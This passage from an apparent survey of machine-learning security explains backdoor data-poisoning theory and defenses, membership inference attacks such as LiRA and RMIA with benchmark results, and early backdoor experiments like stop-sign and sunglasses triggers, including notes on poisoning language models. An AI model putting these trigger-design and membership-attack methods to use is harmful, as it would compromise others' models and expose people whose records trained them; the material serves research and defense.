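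The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are unused, because a random direction lies almost entirely in them when *d* is much larger than *s*. A random trigger of length 1 has a component of length about √(*s*/*d*) within the data's subspace, which is 0.03 for *s* = 10 and *d* = 10,000. If every clean point is at least 0.1 from the boundary between the classes, this component is too short to change any true label. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with high probability once *d* is at least a constant times *s* log(*s*/δ)/γ², where γ is the smallest distance from a clean point to the boundary.

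### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

In the sufficiency theorem, the number of poisoned examples needed is, up to a constant,

*m* ≈ (VC dimension of *H* + log(1/δ)) / ε

The number of poisoned examples that suffices does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can shrink toward zero as the clean dataset grows. In the toy case, this is because clean points have *x*₃ = 0 and so do not constrain the third weight. Suppose the learner has already found the first two weights, 1 and 0. A poisoned example with *x*₁ = −0.6 forces the third weight to be large enough to flip all triggered points with *x*₁ above −0.6, but not necessarily those below. With *m* poisoned examples at random positions, the share of triggered points from the −1 class that might not be flipped averages at most 1/(*m* + 1). That bound is 10% for nine examples and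 1% for 99.

This fits the experimental finding of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), but the theorem does not predict the small numbers found there. A linear classifier in *d* dimensions has a VC dimension of *d* + 1, so with 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 100,000 examples before the constant factor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) points out how large this number can be and proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and a common type of neural network. The attacker does not need to see the training data, but must know some general facts about it and the training procedure. The proof compensates for using only one example by allowing it to be extremely large, and does not consider whether a filter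 would catch it.

The formula also complicates the claim that capacity makes backdoors easier. Spare capacity is necessary, but one memorizable set is enough for one backdoor. The number of examples in the guarantee rises with the VC dimension, because a more flexible class contains more classifiers that fit the poisoned examples without applying the rule to new triggered inputs. The formula gives only an upper limit on the number of examples the attacker needs, so it does not show that larger models are harder to backdoor.

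### When clean data also vary along the trigger

The share of poisoned examples matters again if clean data vary in the trigger's direction. In the toy case without its third coordinate, if the trigger adds 50 to *x*₂, a weight of just over 1/49 on *x*₂ is enough to send every triggered point to +1, and it misclassifies only about 0.5% of clean points. Few owners would notice this backdoor, which exists even though the formal spare capacity is zero. A learner that minimizes mistakes will adopt it only if poisoned examples make up more than about 0.5% of the training set, because below that share, ignoring them causes fewer mistakes than tilting the boundary. Adding clean data can therefore defeat a fixed number of poisoned examples, which was impossible when the clean points had no component in the trigger's direction.

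*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this trade-off for two classes of normally distributed data that vary in every direction. The attacker poisons a share π of one class with a trigger of strength α. In a linear model, the poisoned examples shift the weight along the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input multiplies that shift by α, so the trigger's effect on the output is proportional to πα². To keep the success rate constant as π shrinks, α must grow as π^(−1/2).

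Their second model adds one quadratic unit, which squares the input's component along some direction. They assume that training has already aligned this direction with the trigger. This assumption stands in for feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to its data. The unit's weight is proportional to πα² and its response to a triggered input is proportional to α², so the effect on the output is proportional to πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore scales as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model but only 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic model. For small π, the attack barely changes clean accuracy in either model.

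On simulated data fitted to two MNIST digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic unit and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik also trained the same neural network with its features nearly frozen and with them free to change, and found that a weaker trigger was enough when the features could change. The network's size was the same, so the difference in vulnerability comes from training, not the number of parameters.

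Seddik and Seddik's result explains only part of why the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model is nearly constant, though they offer it as a mechanism for that finding. As the dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes a smaller share of it, so in their formula a trigger of fixed strength eventually fails. If the dataset grows 10,000-fold, the trigger has to become ten times as strong, even with feature learning.

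A stronger trigger in training can make an attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear models with a penalty on large weights, holding fixed the poisoned share and the strength of the test trigger. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then falls. The original toy case shows why. If the training trigger adds 50 to *x*₃ instead of 5, a third weight of just over 0.02 fits every poisoned example. A test trigger of 5 then adds only about 0.1 to the total, too little to flip most points. Flynn and colleagues also prove, for squared-error loss, that the most effective trigger points in the direction where clean data vary least. An unused coordinate is the extreme case, because clean data don't vary along it at all. They saw the same patterns in ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, trained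 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the examples poisoned.

### The effect of poisoning on clean performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much poisoning harms performance on clean data. They trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The rise was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of the poisoned share ε. By contrast, they prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on ε and the clean model sits at a well-defined optimum, a small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε and generally causes harm proportional to ε².

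They solve a simplified regression model exactly to explain other powers. It has *P* features and *D* examples, and each example involves only one randomly chosen feature. For clean examples, the chance that the size variable exceeds *u* is *u*^(−*q*), with *q* above 1, so a few examples are very large and carry much of the signal. Poisoned examples have ordinary inputs but shifted labels. The learner limits each example's influence by clipping it at a level τ. A higher τ preserves more of the clean signal but lets each poisoned example do more harm, and the theory assumes that τ takes the best value for each ε.

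When *P* and *D* grow in proportion, each feature appears in only a few examples. A poisoned example can then dominate its feature and cause a squared error of about τ², although this happens to only a share of the features proportional to ε. Leaving out constants, the added error is

τ^(−*q*) + ετ²

The two terms balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(*q*+2)), which makes the added error proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)). When there are far more examples than features, every feature has plenty of clean data to dilute the poisoned data. The added error is then (τ^(−(*q*−1)) + ετ)², and the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/*q*).

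| Setting | Added error is proportional to | With *q* = 2 | Effect of 100 times less poison when *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth problem | ε² | ε² | 10,000 times less harm |
| Far more examples than features | ε^(2−2/*q*) | ε | 100 times less harm |
| Examples and features in fixed proportion | ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)) | √ε | 10 times less harm |

For *q* above about 1.24, small amounts of poison do the most harm when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. This is a kind of capacity effect, since the number of features is also the number of parameters, but the poison does general damage rather than planting a hidden rule.

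Halder and colleagues' theory relates the poisoned share of the training data, ε, to lost quality on clean data. It does not measure whether a trigger works, so it does not conflict with the constant-count results, which concern the number of poisoned examples. If an attacker adds the same number of poisoned documents to ever larger datasets, ε shrinks and the formulas predict less and less harm to clean performance. The backdoor could still work, and it would be harder to notice. This prediction is uncertain, however, because Halder and colleagues warn that the power law seen in language models may not extend to very small shares. Applying their regression model to language models also depends on assumptions about training that they have not proved.

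### Robust learning and filtering

A defender could try to remove the poisoned examples or to find a training method that works despite them. Manoj and Blum prove that these tasks are nearly equivalent. They define a robust loss, which counts an example as a mistake if the classifier mislabels it with any permitted trigger or with none. A classifier with low robust loss on new data resists every permitted trigger.

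Minimizing the robust loss on the training set can also reveal an attack. A classifier that resists triggers must give patched examples their true labels, but the poisoned examples are patched examples with the opposite labels. With enough poisoned examples, no classifier can have a low robust loss on the whole training set, and the learner can reject the data as corrupted. In a trial with neural networks on MNIST, the trigger was a faint X in the corner of the image. The robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and the networks with low robust training loss also had low robust loss on test images.

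The equivalence has two directions:

- **From a filter to a robust classifier.** Suppose that at most a third of the training set is poisoned, and that a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples while removing enough poison to make a low robust loss possible. The learner can then minimize the robust loss on what is left.
- **From a robust learner to a filter.** Suppose that at most a sixth of the training set is poisoned. The defender splits the data in half at random, trains a robust classifier on each half, and uses it to check the other half. A robust classifier gives poisoned examples their true labels, which contradict the attacker's, so the defender deletes every example that it gets "wrong".

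The equivalence is not exact, because the second direction needs a learner that tolerates twice the share of poison that the filter will face. Both directions assume plenty of clean data, a finite VC dimension for the robust loss, and a defender who knows which patches are possible. The equivalence extends to computing time only where the robust loss is easy to minimize, as it is for linear classifiers with simple sets of small patches. Under these assumptions, a defender cannot avoid the filtering problem by inventing a better training method, because any method that worked could be turned into a filter.

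A learner can also remove some of the spare capacity. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean classes with every point at least γ from the boundary, and the learner accepts only classifiers that achieve this margin on the whole training set. A clean example and its poisoned copy have opposite labels, so they must lie on opposite sides of the boundary and at least 2γ apart. A trigger of length at most γ cannot move an example that far. With enough clean and poisoned examples, training therefore fails to find an acceptable classifier, so the learner knows that something is wrong.

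*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in classifiers that no efficient method can detect by inspecting the finished model. This does not contradict Manoj and Blum's results, because their attacker can only add examples to the training set and their defender controls the training.

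### How far the proofs reach

Manoj and Blum's theorems require a classifier that fits all the training data perfectly, including the poisoned examples. Real datasets contain ambiguous inputs and wrong labels, and many large models finish training without fitting everything. With the strong trigger on *x*₂, an attack that is impossible under a perfect fit becomes possible when the classifier is allowed errors on 0.5% of clean points. Zero spare capacity therefore rules out a perfect backdoor, but not one that slightly reduces accuracy.

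The defense theorems depend more heavily on the defender knowing the class of triggers. A defender who prepares for small pixel patches has no guarantee against a color change or a particular phrase. The framework also excludes clean-label attacks, because its first condition requires every poisoned example to have the wrong label.

The proofs cover any classifier that minimizes the number of training mistakes, but they do not directly cover gradient descent on deep networks. Gradient descent favors some of these classifiers over others and may learn a simple trigger from far fewer examples than the theorem requires. Manoj and Blum note that VC dimension cannot explain why deep networks generalize, so their results do not automatically apply to these networks. A deep network that can fit random labels very probably has spare capacity in the informal sense, but the theorems do not establish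 how many poisoned examples it would take to use that capacity, or whether that number changes as the network grows.

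## Membership inference experiments on classifiers

### Reference models and a trained attack

Shokri and colleagues published the first membership inference attack on neural networks that needs only black-box access. It relies on reference models and has four steps:

1. Collect data of the same kind as the target's training data and train several reference models on it. If a commercial service trained the target, use the same service.
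2. Query each reference model with its own training examples and with an equal number of other examples. Label the first set of outputs "in" and the second "out".
3. Train an attack classifier on these labeled outputs. It receives the full list of confidences, and each class has its own attack classifier.
4. Query the target model with the example in question and pass the output to the attack classifier.

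The researchers tested this on CIFAR images, handwritten digits, US census records, location check-ins from Bangkok, shopping histories and Texas hospital records. In the shopping data, each of 197,324 records shows which of 600 products a customer bought, and the model assigns the customer to one of up to 100 shopping styles. The hospital model predicts which of 100 procedures a patient underwent. The attacker trained between 10 and 100 reference models, depending on the dataset. Half of the test examples were members, so guessing gives a precision (the share of "member" answers that are right) of 50%. Against models from Google's commercial training service, the results were:

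| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Shopping | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
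| Shopping | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

On the 100-class shopping data, the attack identified 99.4% of members with a precision of 93.5%, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%.

The attack does not always need real data. Shokri and colleagues also generated synthetic records by starting from random ones and changing a few features at a time, keeping each change that raised the target's confidence in a chosen class. Each synthetic record took about 156 queries. With reference models trained on these records, the attack reached 89.6% precision on the 100-class shopping data, but it now found only 53% of members. The attack failed on a few rare classes, for which the search could not produce realistic records.

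### Loss thresholds and attacks that see only the label

The loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues takes much less computation than the trained attack classifier, because the attacker needs only a cutoff and can set it with a single reference model. Carlini and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same networks. The attack classifier was about as accurate as the loss threshold on CIFAR-10 (59.6% against 59.4%) and less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes (74.5% against 78.0%). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold identified no members, and the attack classifier identified only 0.3% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100.

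A model's owner might hide the confidence scores and return only the predicted label. Shokri and colleagues found that this lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66% on the shopping data and from 83% to 73% on the hospital data. Some leakage remains because the model makes fewer mistakes on members than on non-members, and its mistakes on the two groups differ.

Later label-only attacks use more queries to make up for the missing confidences. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that alters the input little by little until the predicted label changes. If this takes a large change, the attacker answers "member", assuming that training makes a model's answers more stable around the examples it has fitted. Carlini and colleagues note that label-only attacks can match the average accuracy of attacks that see the confidences, but leave open whether they work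 at low false positive rates.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss threshold applies the same cutoff to easy and hard examples. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues had proposed a separate threshold for each example, and Carlini and colleagues developed this idea into the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. For a given example, it works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a dataset. About half of them train on the example (the "in" models) and the rest do not (the "out" models). The same set of models serves for every example in the dataset.
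2. Record each model's confidence *p* in the correct label and rescale it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raw confidences crowd together near 0 and 1, but the rescaled scores roughly follow a normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores.
4. Query the target model, rescale its confidence, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

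Suppose that the "in" curve for a photograph has a mean of 4 and the "out" curve a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. These means correspond to confidences of about 98% and 88%. If the target model's confidence is 98.9%, the score is 4.5 and the ratio is

exp(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

A score of 4.5 is therefore about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the photograph. For an easier photograph, with means of 4.6 and 4.4, the same score gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. The loss threshold treats both photographs the same. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, even a ratio of 20 raises the probability of membership to only about 17%.

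No test catches more members at a given false positive rate than a threshold on the exact likelihood ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to a single score and assumes that the scores are normally distributed. This assumption helps at low false positive rates, because a fitted curve extends beyond the observed scores. An attacker who instead counts how many "out" models reach a given score cannot measure a false positive rate below 1 in 256 with 256 models.

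Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA and earlier attacks with 256 reference models:

| Attack | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Trained attack classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Separate threshold for each example | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Attack on unusual examples only | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
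| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

Among the earlier attacks, those with the lowest average accuracy caught the most members at a low false positive rate. LiRA did best on both measures. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of members and non-members, it flagged about one non-member for every 84 members. The target network had a test accuracy of 92%, and the researchers had trained it with the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

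LiRA makes four additions to the loss threshold attack, and each one increased the share of members caught on CIFAR-10. Setting a separate threshold for each example raised the share from 0% to 1.7%, rescaling the confidence raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. It reached 8.4% when the attacker also queried mirrored and shifted copies of the image, which the network would have seen in training.

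The attack worked equally well when the reference models shared no training data with the target, although it weakened when their data came from a different source. It also worked on image networks trained and published by another developer. Against one of these, ResNet-34, it identified about 5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, and about 4% when the reference models had a different design.

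### Fewer reference models

LiRA's main drawback is that it requires training many reference models. Results worsen quickly with fewer than 64, because a few scores are not enough to fit a curve. An attacker who learns of a new example must also train new models on it. Carlini and colleagues offer an "offline" version that uses only "out" models and calculates the probability of a score at least as high as the target's if the example were a non-member. In the worked example, a non-member would score 4.5 or more about 0.6% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this version identified 7.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

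Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduce the number of reference models by comparing the example with other examples from the same population. Their attack, RMIA, computes a ratio for each example:

*r*(*x*) = target model's confidence on *x* / average confidence of the reference models on *x*

If the target's confidence is 90% and the reference average is 60%, *r* is 1.5. The attacker also computes *r* for many comparison examples, and the RMIA score is the share of them for which the tested example's *r* is at least a chosen factor times theirs. With a factor of 1, flagging every example that scores 0.99 or more gives a false positive rate of about 1%. The reference models only need to supply an average for each example, and even one or two can give a rough estimate of it. The comparison examples show how large a ratio is normal for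 non-members.

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks compared as follows:

| Reference models | AUC: LiRA | AUC: RMIA | Members caught at a 0.01% false positive rate: LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 254 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3.39% | 4.31% |

In the four-model comparison, LiRA had the benefit of training half of its models on the examples under attack, while RMIA trained none of its models on them. RMIA's advantage is large with few models but mostly disappears with many, and LiRA had a slightly higher AUC with 254 models on CIFAR-100. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also report that LiRA's offline version performed much worse in their tests than in the original work, even though they used the original code.

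RMIA performed particularly well when the non-members came from a different source than the training data. In that test, LiRA's offline version did little better than guessing. Performance in this setting matters to an attacker who tries to extract training data by generating a huge number of candidates and checking which ones were in the training set, since most of them will look nothing like it.

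RMIA's score is a count, so it can take only a limited number of values. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace it with a continuous score, which they call InfoRMIA:

score = log *r*(*x*) − average of log *r*(*z*) over the comparison examples *z*

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. When the attacker is testing a single model, the second term is the same for every *x*, so the ranking depends only on *r*(*x*). RMIA's count also rises with *r*(*x*), so by these formulas the two attacks rank examples in the same order except where the count produces ties. Ties are most harmful among the highest scores, where RMIA gives every example that beats all the comparison examples a score of 1, however far ahead it is, and the attacker cannot set a threshold that separates them.

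With four reference models and 10,000 comparison examples on CIFAR-10, InfoRMIA identified 5.82% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, while LiRA identified 0.12% and RMIA identified none. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.833 for InfoRMIA and RMIA and 0.824 for LiRA. With only 1,000 comparison examples, RMIA's AUC fell to 0.823 while InfoRMIA's stayed the same. On the shopping data, InfoRMIA did better than the other two attacks but identified only 0.32% of members and had an AUC of 0.575. These networks were trained without mirrored or shifted images, so the CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

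### How rankings depend on the test

The comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own attacks. Two larger benchmarks compare many attacks developed by others and show that the attacks' ranking can change depending on the test.

He et al. ran nine attacks against networks of four designs on six image datasets, with and without defenses, in 1,296 scenarios. The best attack was a trained classifier that received the network's confidences and whether its prediction was correct, and the worst used only whether the prediction was correct. None of the nine adjusts for the difficulty of individual examples as LiRA does, so this ranking does not show which attack is best at low false positive rates.

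The benchmark also tested whether an attacker needs reference data from the same dataset as the target model's training data. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the attack was 98.2% accurate when the reference model's data came from CIFAR-100 and 98.3% accurate when it came from images collected on the internet. Carlini and colleagues did find that mismatched data made attacks less successful, but they measured success at a low false positive rate, where small errors in the reference models matter more.

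*SoK* (Niu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 attacks, including LiRA, in 588 scenarios. The researchers varied the choice of test examples and the share of examples on which an attack may decline to answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues had a membership advantage of 0.35, slightly above the 0.33 of an attack that sees only the label. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack had the higher advantage, 0.71 to 0.59. The ranking of LiRA and another attack that uses reference models also depended on which feature of the test the researchers varied.

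The loss threshold attack was among the three most effective attacks in 85% of the cases in one group of scenarios, even though it fails at low false positive rates. Some of these scenarios are artificial because Niu and colleagues selected test examples according to the target model's outputs, and an attacker would not normally encounter a set of people chosen this way. The benchmark is better evidence that attack rankings are fragile than that any particular attack is best.

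### What raises leakage

In the most direct test of how network size affects membership inference, Carlini and colleagues trained plain image networks with 16, 32 and 64 filters, and Wide ResNets (a family of deeper image networks) with widths of 1, 2 and 10. Within each family, larger networks were easier to attack. The data and training procedure were the same, so size caused the difference, but perhaps indirectly. A larger network may also fit its training data more closely or classify new images more accurately, and the experiment did not control for either effect.

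The same researchers compared leakage with the gap between training and test accuracy across many CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with larger gaps tended to leak more, but some networks with identical gaps differed in leakage by a factor of 100. More accurate networks also leaked more. Overfitting measured this way therefore leaves much of the variation in leakage unexplained. The rest is not necessarily due to capacity, because the networks also differed in design, optimizer and the use of altered training images.

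Two sets of smaller experiments isolate the effect of capacity better, but their results conflict. In simulations by Tan and colleagues, leakage rose with the number of random units. Smorodinsky and colleagues varied the width of a shallow network and found no such effect. Their attack detects examples on the margin. The share of training examples there stayed about the same as width changed, and almost no new examples reached the margin at any width. Tan and colleagues trained only the final weights, while Smorodinsky and colleagues trained networks that were already wide enough to fit all of their few examples. Once a network can fit all its training examples, extra width may not make this kind of attack easier.

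Longer training can raise leakage without any change in capacity. Smorodinsky and colleagues found that more passes over the data put more training examples on the margin and left fewer new examples at or above it. On Amazon's training service, Shokri and colleagues raised the maximum number of passes from 10 to 100 and also strengthened regularization, and the attack's typical precision on the shopping data rose from 74% to 84%. Google's model had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the more heavily trained Amazon model (about 34 percentage points versus 50), yet the attack on it was more precise, at 94%. This suggests that overfitting is not the only cause of leakage, but the comparison does not identify another because the services did not disclose what kind of models they trained.

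More training data usually lowers leakage. When Shokri and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 2,500 to 15,000 images, median precision fell from 78% to 71%. On CIFAR-100, an increase from 4,600 to 29,540 images lowered it only from 100% to 97%. The capacity and overfitting explanations both predict a fall, since more data leaves less capacity per example and narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. The networks in these tests were badly overfitted. Even with the largest training sets, test accuracy was 60% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100.

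The number of classes has a much larger effect in the shopping data, where precision rose from 50.5% with two classes to 93.5% with 100. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model has to remember more about its training data to distinguish more classes, and that a longer list of confidences gives the attacker more information. But the accuracy gap also rose from 1.5 to 34 percentage points, so the experiment confounds the number of classes with overfitting.

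Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, regrouped the same satellite images into 62, 16 or 4 classes. Average leakage again fell as the number of classes fell, but one group of images stayed just as exposed. LiRA identified about 6% of that group's members at a 0.1% false positive rate in all three versions. The paper focuses on groups for which a usually helpful clue is misleading. In one set of bird photographs, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so a waterbird on land is an exception. The most exposed group in that set was about ten times as vulnerable as a group that fits the pattern, a difference that an average over the whole dataset would hide. Training methods meant to reduce reliance on the misleading clue improved accuracy on the exceptions but did not consistently reduce their leakage.

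### Outliers and the privacy onion

Carlini and colleagues tested directly whether unusual examples leak more. They added 1,000 images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, trained reference models and measured how far apart the "in" and "out" curves were for each added image:

distance = |mean of "in" − mean of "out"| / (standard deviation of "in" + standard deviation of "out")

The photograph in the worked example has a distance of 1, while ordinary CIFAR-10 images had distances close to 0. Correctly labeled images of the same kinds of objects from another collection had somewhat larger distances, randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images had larger ones still, and CIFAR-10 test images with random labels had the largest. A network can learn these last labels only by memorizing them, as in the random-label experiment. Because the network design and training were the same for all the images,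 the differences come from the data, which fits Feldman's argument about rare examples.

This suggests a simple way to protect privacy, which is to delete the most exposed examples and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 small networks to measure how exposed each image was, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and trained new networks on the other 45,000.

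| Images attacked with LiRA | Members caught at a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, original networks | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed, original networks | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, networks retrained without the other 5,000 | 0.6% |

The retrained networks exposed images that had previously been safe, so the removal improved privacy by a factor of about 2, rather than the 15 expected if exposure were a fixed property of each image. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion, since removing one layer exposes the next.

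They tested several explanations for the effect. Two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images, so measurement noise was too small to explain it. Removing 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success, so the smaller training set was not responsible either. The effect also persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicates from the data.

Another possible explanation for the onion effect was that a network can memorize only a limited number of examples, so deleting some frees capacity for others. To test this, the researchers replaced the 5,000 deleted images with 5,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images, which a network also has to memorize. If freed capacity had caused the effect, these replacements should have used it up and left the remaining images as safe as before, but the effect persisted.

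The most likely explanation is that an image's exposure depends on the other images in the training set. An unusual picture of a frog may be easy to classify because the training set contains a few even stranger ones like it. Without them, it becomes an outlier and the network has to memorize it. The same thing could happen when people ask a company to remove their records from a model. If the people most at risk ask first, retraining without their data can expose others who were previously safe.

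## Backdoor experiments on classifiers

### How a network learns a trigger

Manoj and Blum prove when a classifier with a backdoor exists, but not that ordinary training will find it. In experiments, training usually finds one easily. An attacker who poisons the data does not have to change the training algorithm, because the algorithm lowers the loss on every example it receives. With clean examples (*x*, *y*) and poisoned examples (*x̂*, *ŷ*), it looks for weights that minimize a total with two parts:

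Σᵢ L(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + Σⱼ L(*f*(*x̂*ⱼ), *ŷ*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the network and L is the loss. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective in this form. The first sum trains normal accuracy and the second trains the backdoor. An attacker who also runs the training can weight the two sums differently. For example, *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the first part by 1 − α and the second by α.

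Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images carry a white square and the label "dog", although none of them shows a dog. A network that judges these images by their content might give "dog" a confidence of 1%, which means a loss of 4.6 per image and about 2,300 in total. The network could reduce this loss by memorizing each of the 500 images, but a single unit that detects the square and raises the output for "dog" reduces the loss on all of them at once. If no clean image contains the square, the unit does not raise the loss on clean data, so training does not penalize it.

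*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, tracked this process in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was blended into the whole image, poisoned examples pulled the weights harder than clean ones and in more similar directions, probably because they all had the same target label. The loss usually fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, especially when the trigger was strong and a large share of the training data was poisoned. The exception was a small patch, which the network eventually learned, but more slowly than the clean images, perhaps because random changes to the training images disturb such a small pattern.

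A backdoor trigger works poorly when clean examples already contain something like it. Abad and colleagues found that a black square in the corner of an MNIST digit made a poor trigger because the corners of these images are already black. A white square in the same place worked.

### The first experiments

The first experiments date from 2017, when Gu and colleagues began with MNIST and a small network with an accuracy of 99.5%. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where clean digits are always dark. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. Across all 90 pairs of digits, the single-pixel backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images and raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

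In a harder version, the trigger turned every digit into the next one, so the network had to recognize both the trigger and the digit. It did so on 99.4% of triggered images, and its accuracy on clean images was as high as before. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger, which suggests that the network had built the trigger detector that an attacker might otherwise have added separately. The attack used a lot of poisoned data by later standards, since the researchers described 10% of the training set as a small share. They also changed the training settings in some cases.

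Their second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and the attackers wanted the network to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
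|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then tested whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts the network to another task. A user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers (the layers that extract visual features) and retrains the rest from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network built the same way from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. The backdoor therefore survived but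 was weaker, since the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the US network also responded to it in the Swedish one, because the user had not retrained the layers that contained them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that five poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor a face recognition system. Their attacker could add examples to the training set, which held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, but did not know the network or the other data. In the smallest attack, the researchers made five copies of one person's photograph, added slight random noise to each, and labeled them as someone else. The trained network then gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to new noisy copies of it every time, in all ten repetitions. Its clean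 accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison.

That backdoor works only for near-copies of one photograph. To make a trigger that anyone could use, the researchers pasted the same pair of purple sunglasses onto different faces. With 57 poisoned images, about 90% of faces with the sunglasses were classified as the target person. Those 57 images were about 0.01% of the training set, but they would make up around a tenth of the images under the target's name if the target already had about 470, the average per person.

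The attack also worked with real glasses, though less reliably. The researchers photographed five volunteers wearing them and tested each one on a network that had not been trained on that person's face. With sunglasses, two volunteers passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples. The other three did not reach that rate even with 200.

### What later attacks change

**Blended triggers.** An attacker can mix a faint pattern into the whole image instead of covering part of it. Chen and colleagues computed α × pattern + (1 − α) × image for each pixel. With 115 poisoned training images, made using a random-noise pattern and α = 0.2, the model's accuracy on clean images was 97.8%. The attack succeeded on 54% of test images blended at the same α, and on 97% of those blended at α = 0.5. The poisoned training images can therefore be harder to notice than the images used in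 the attack.

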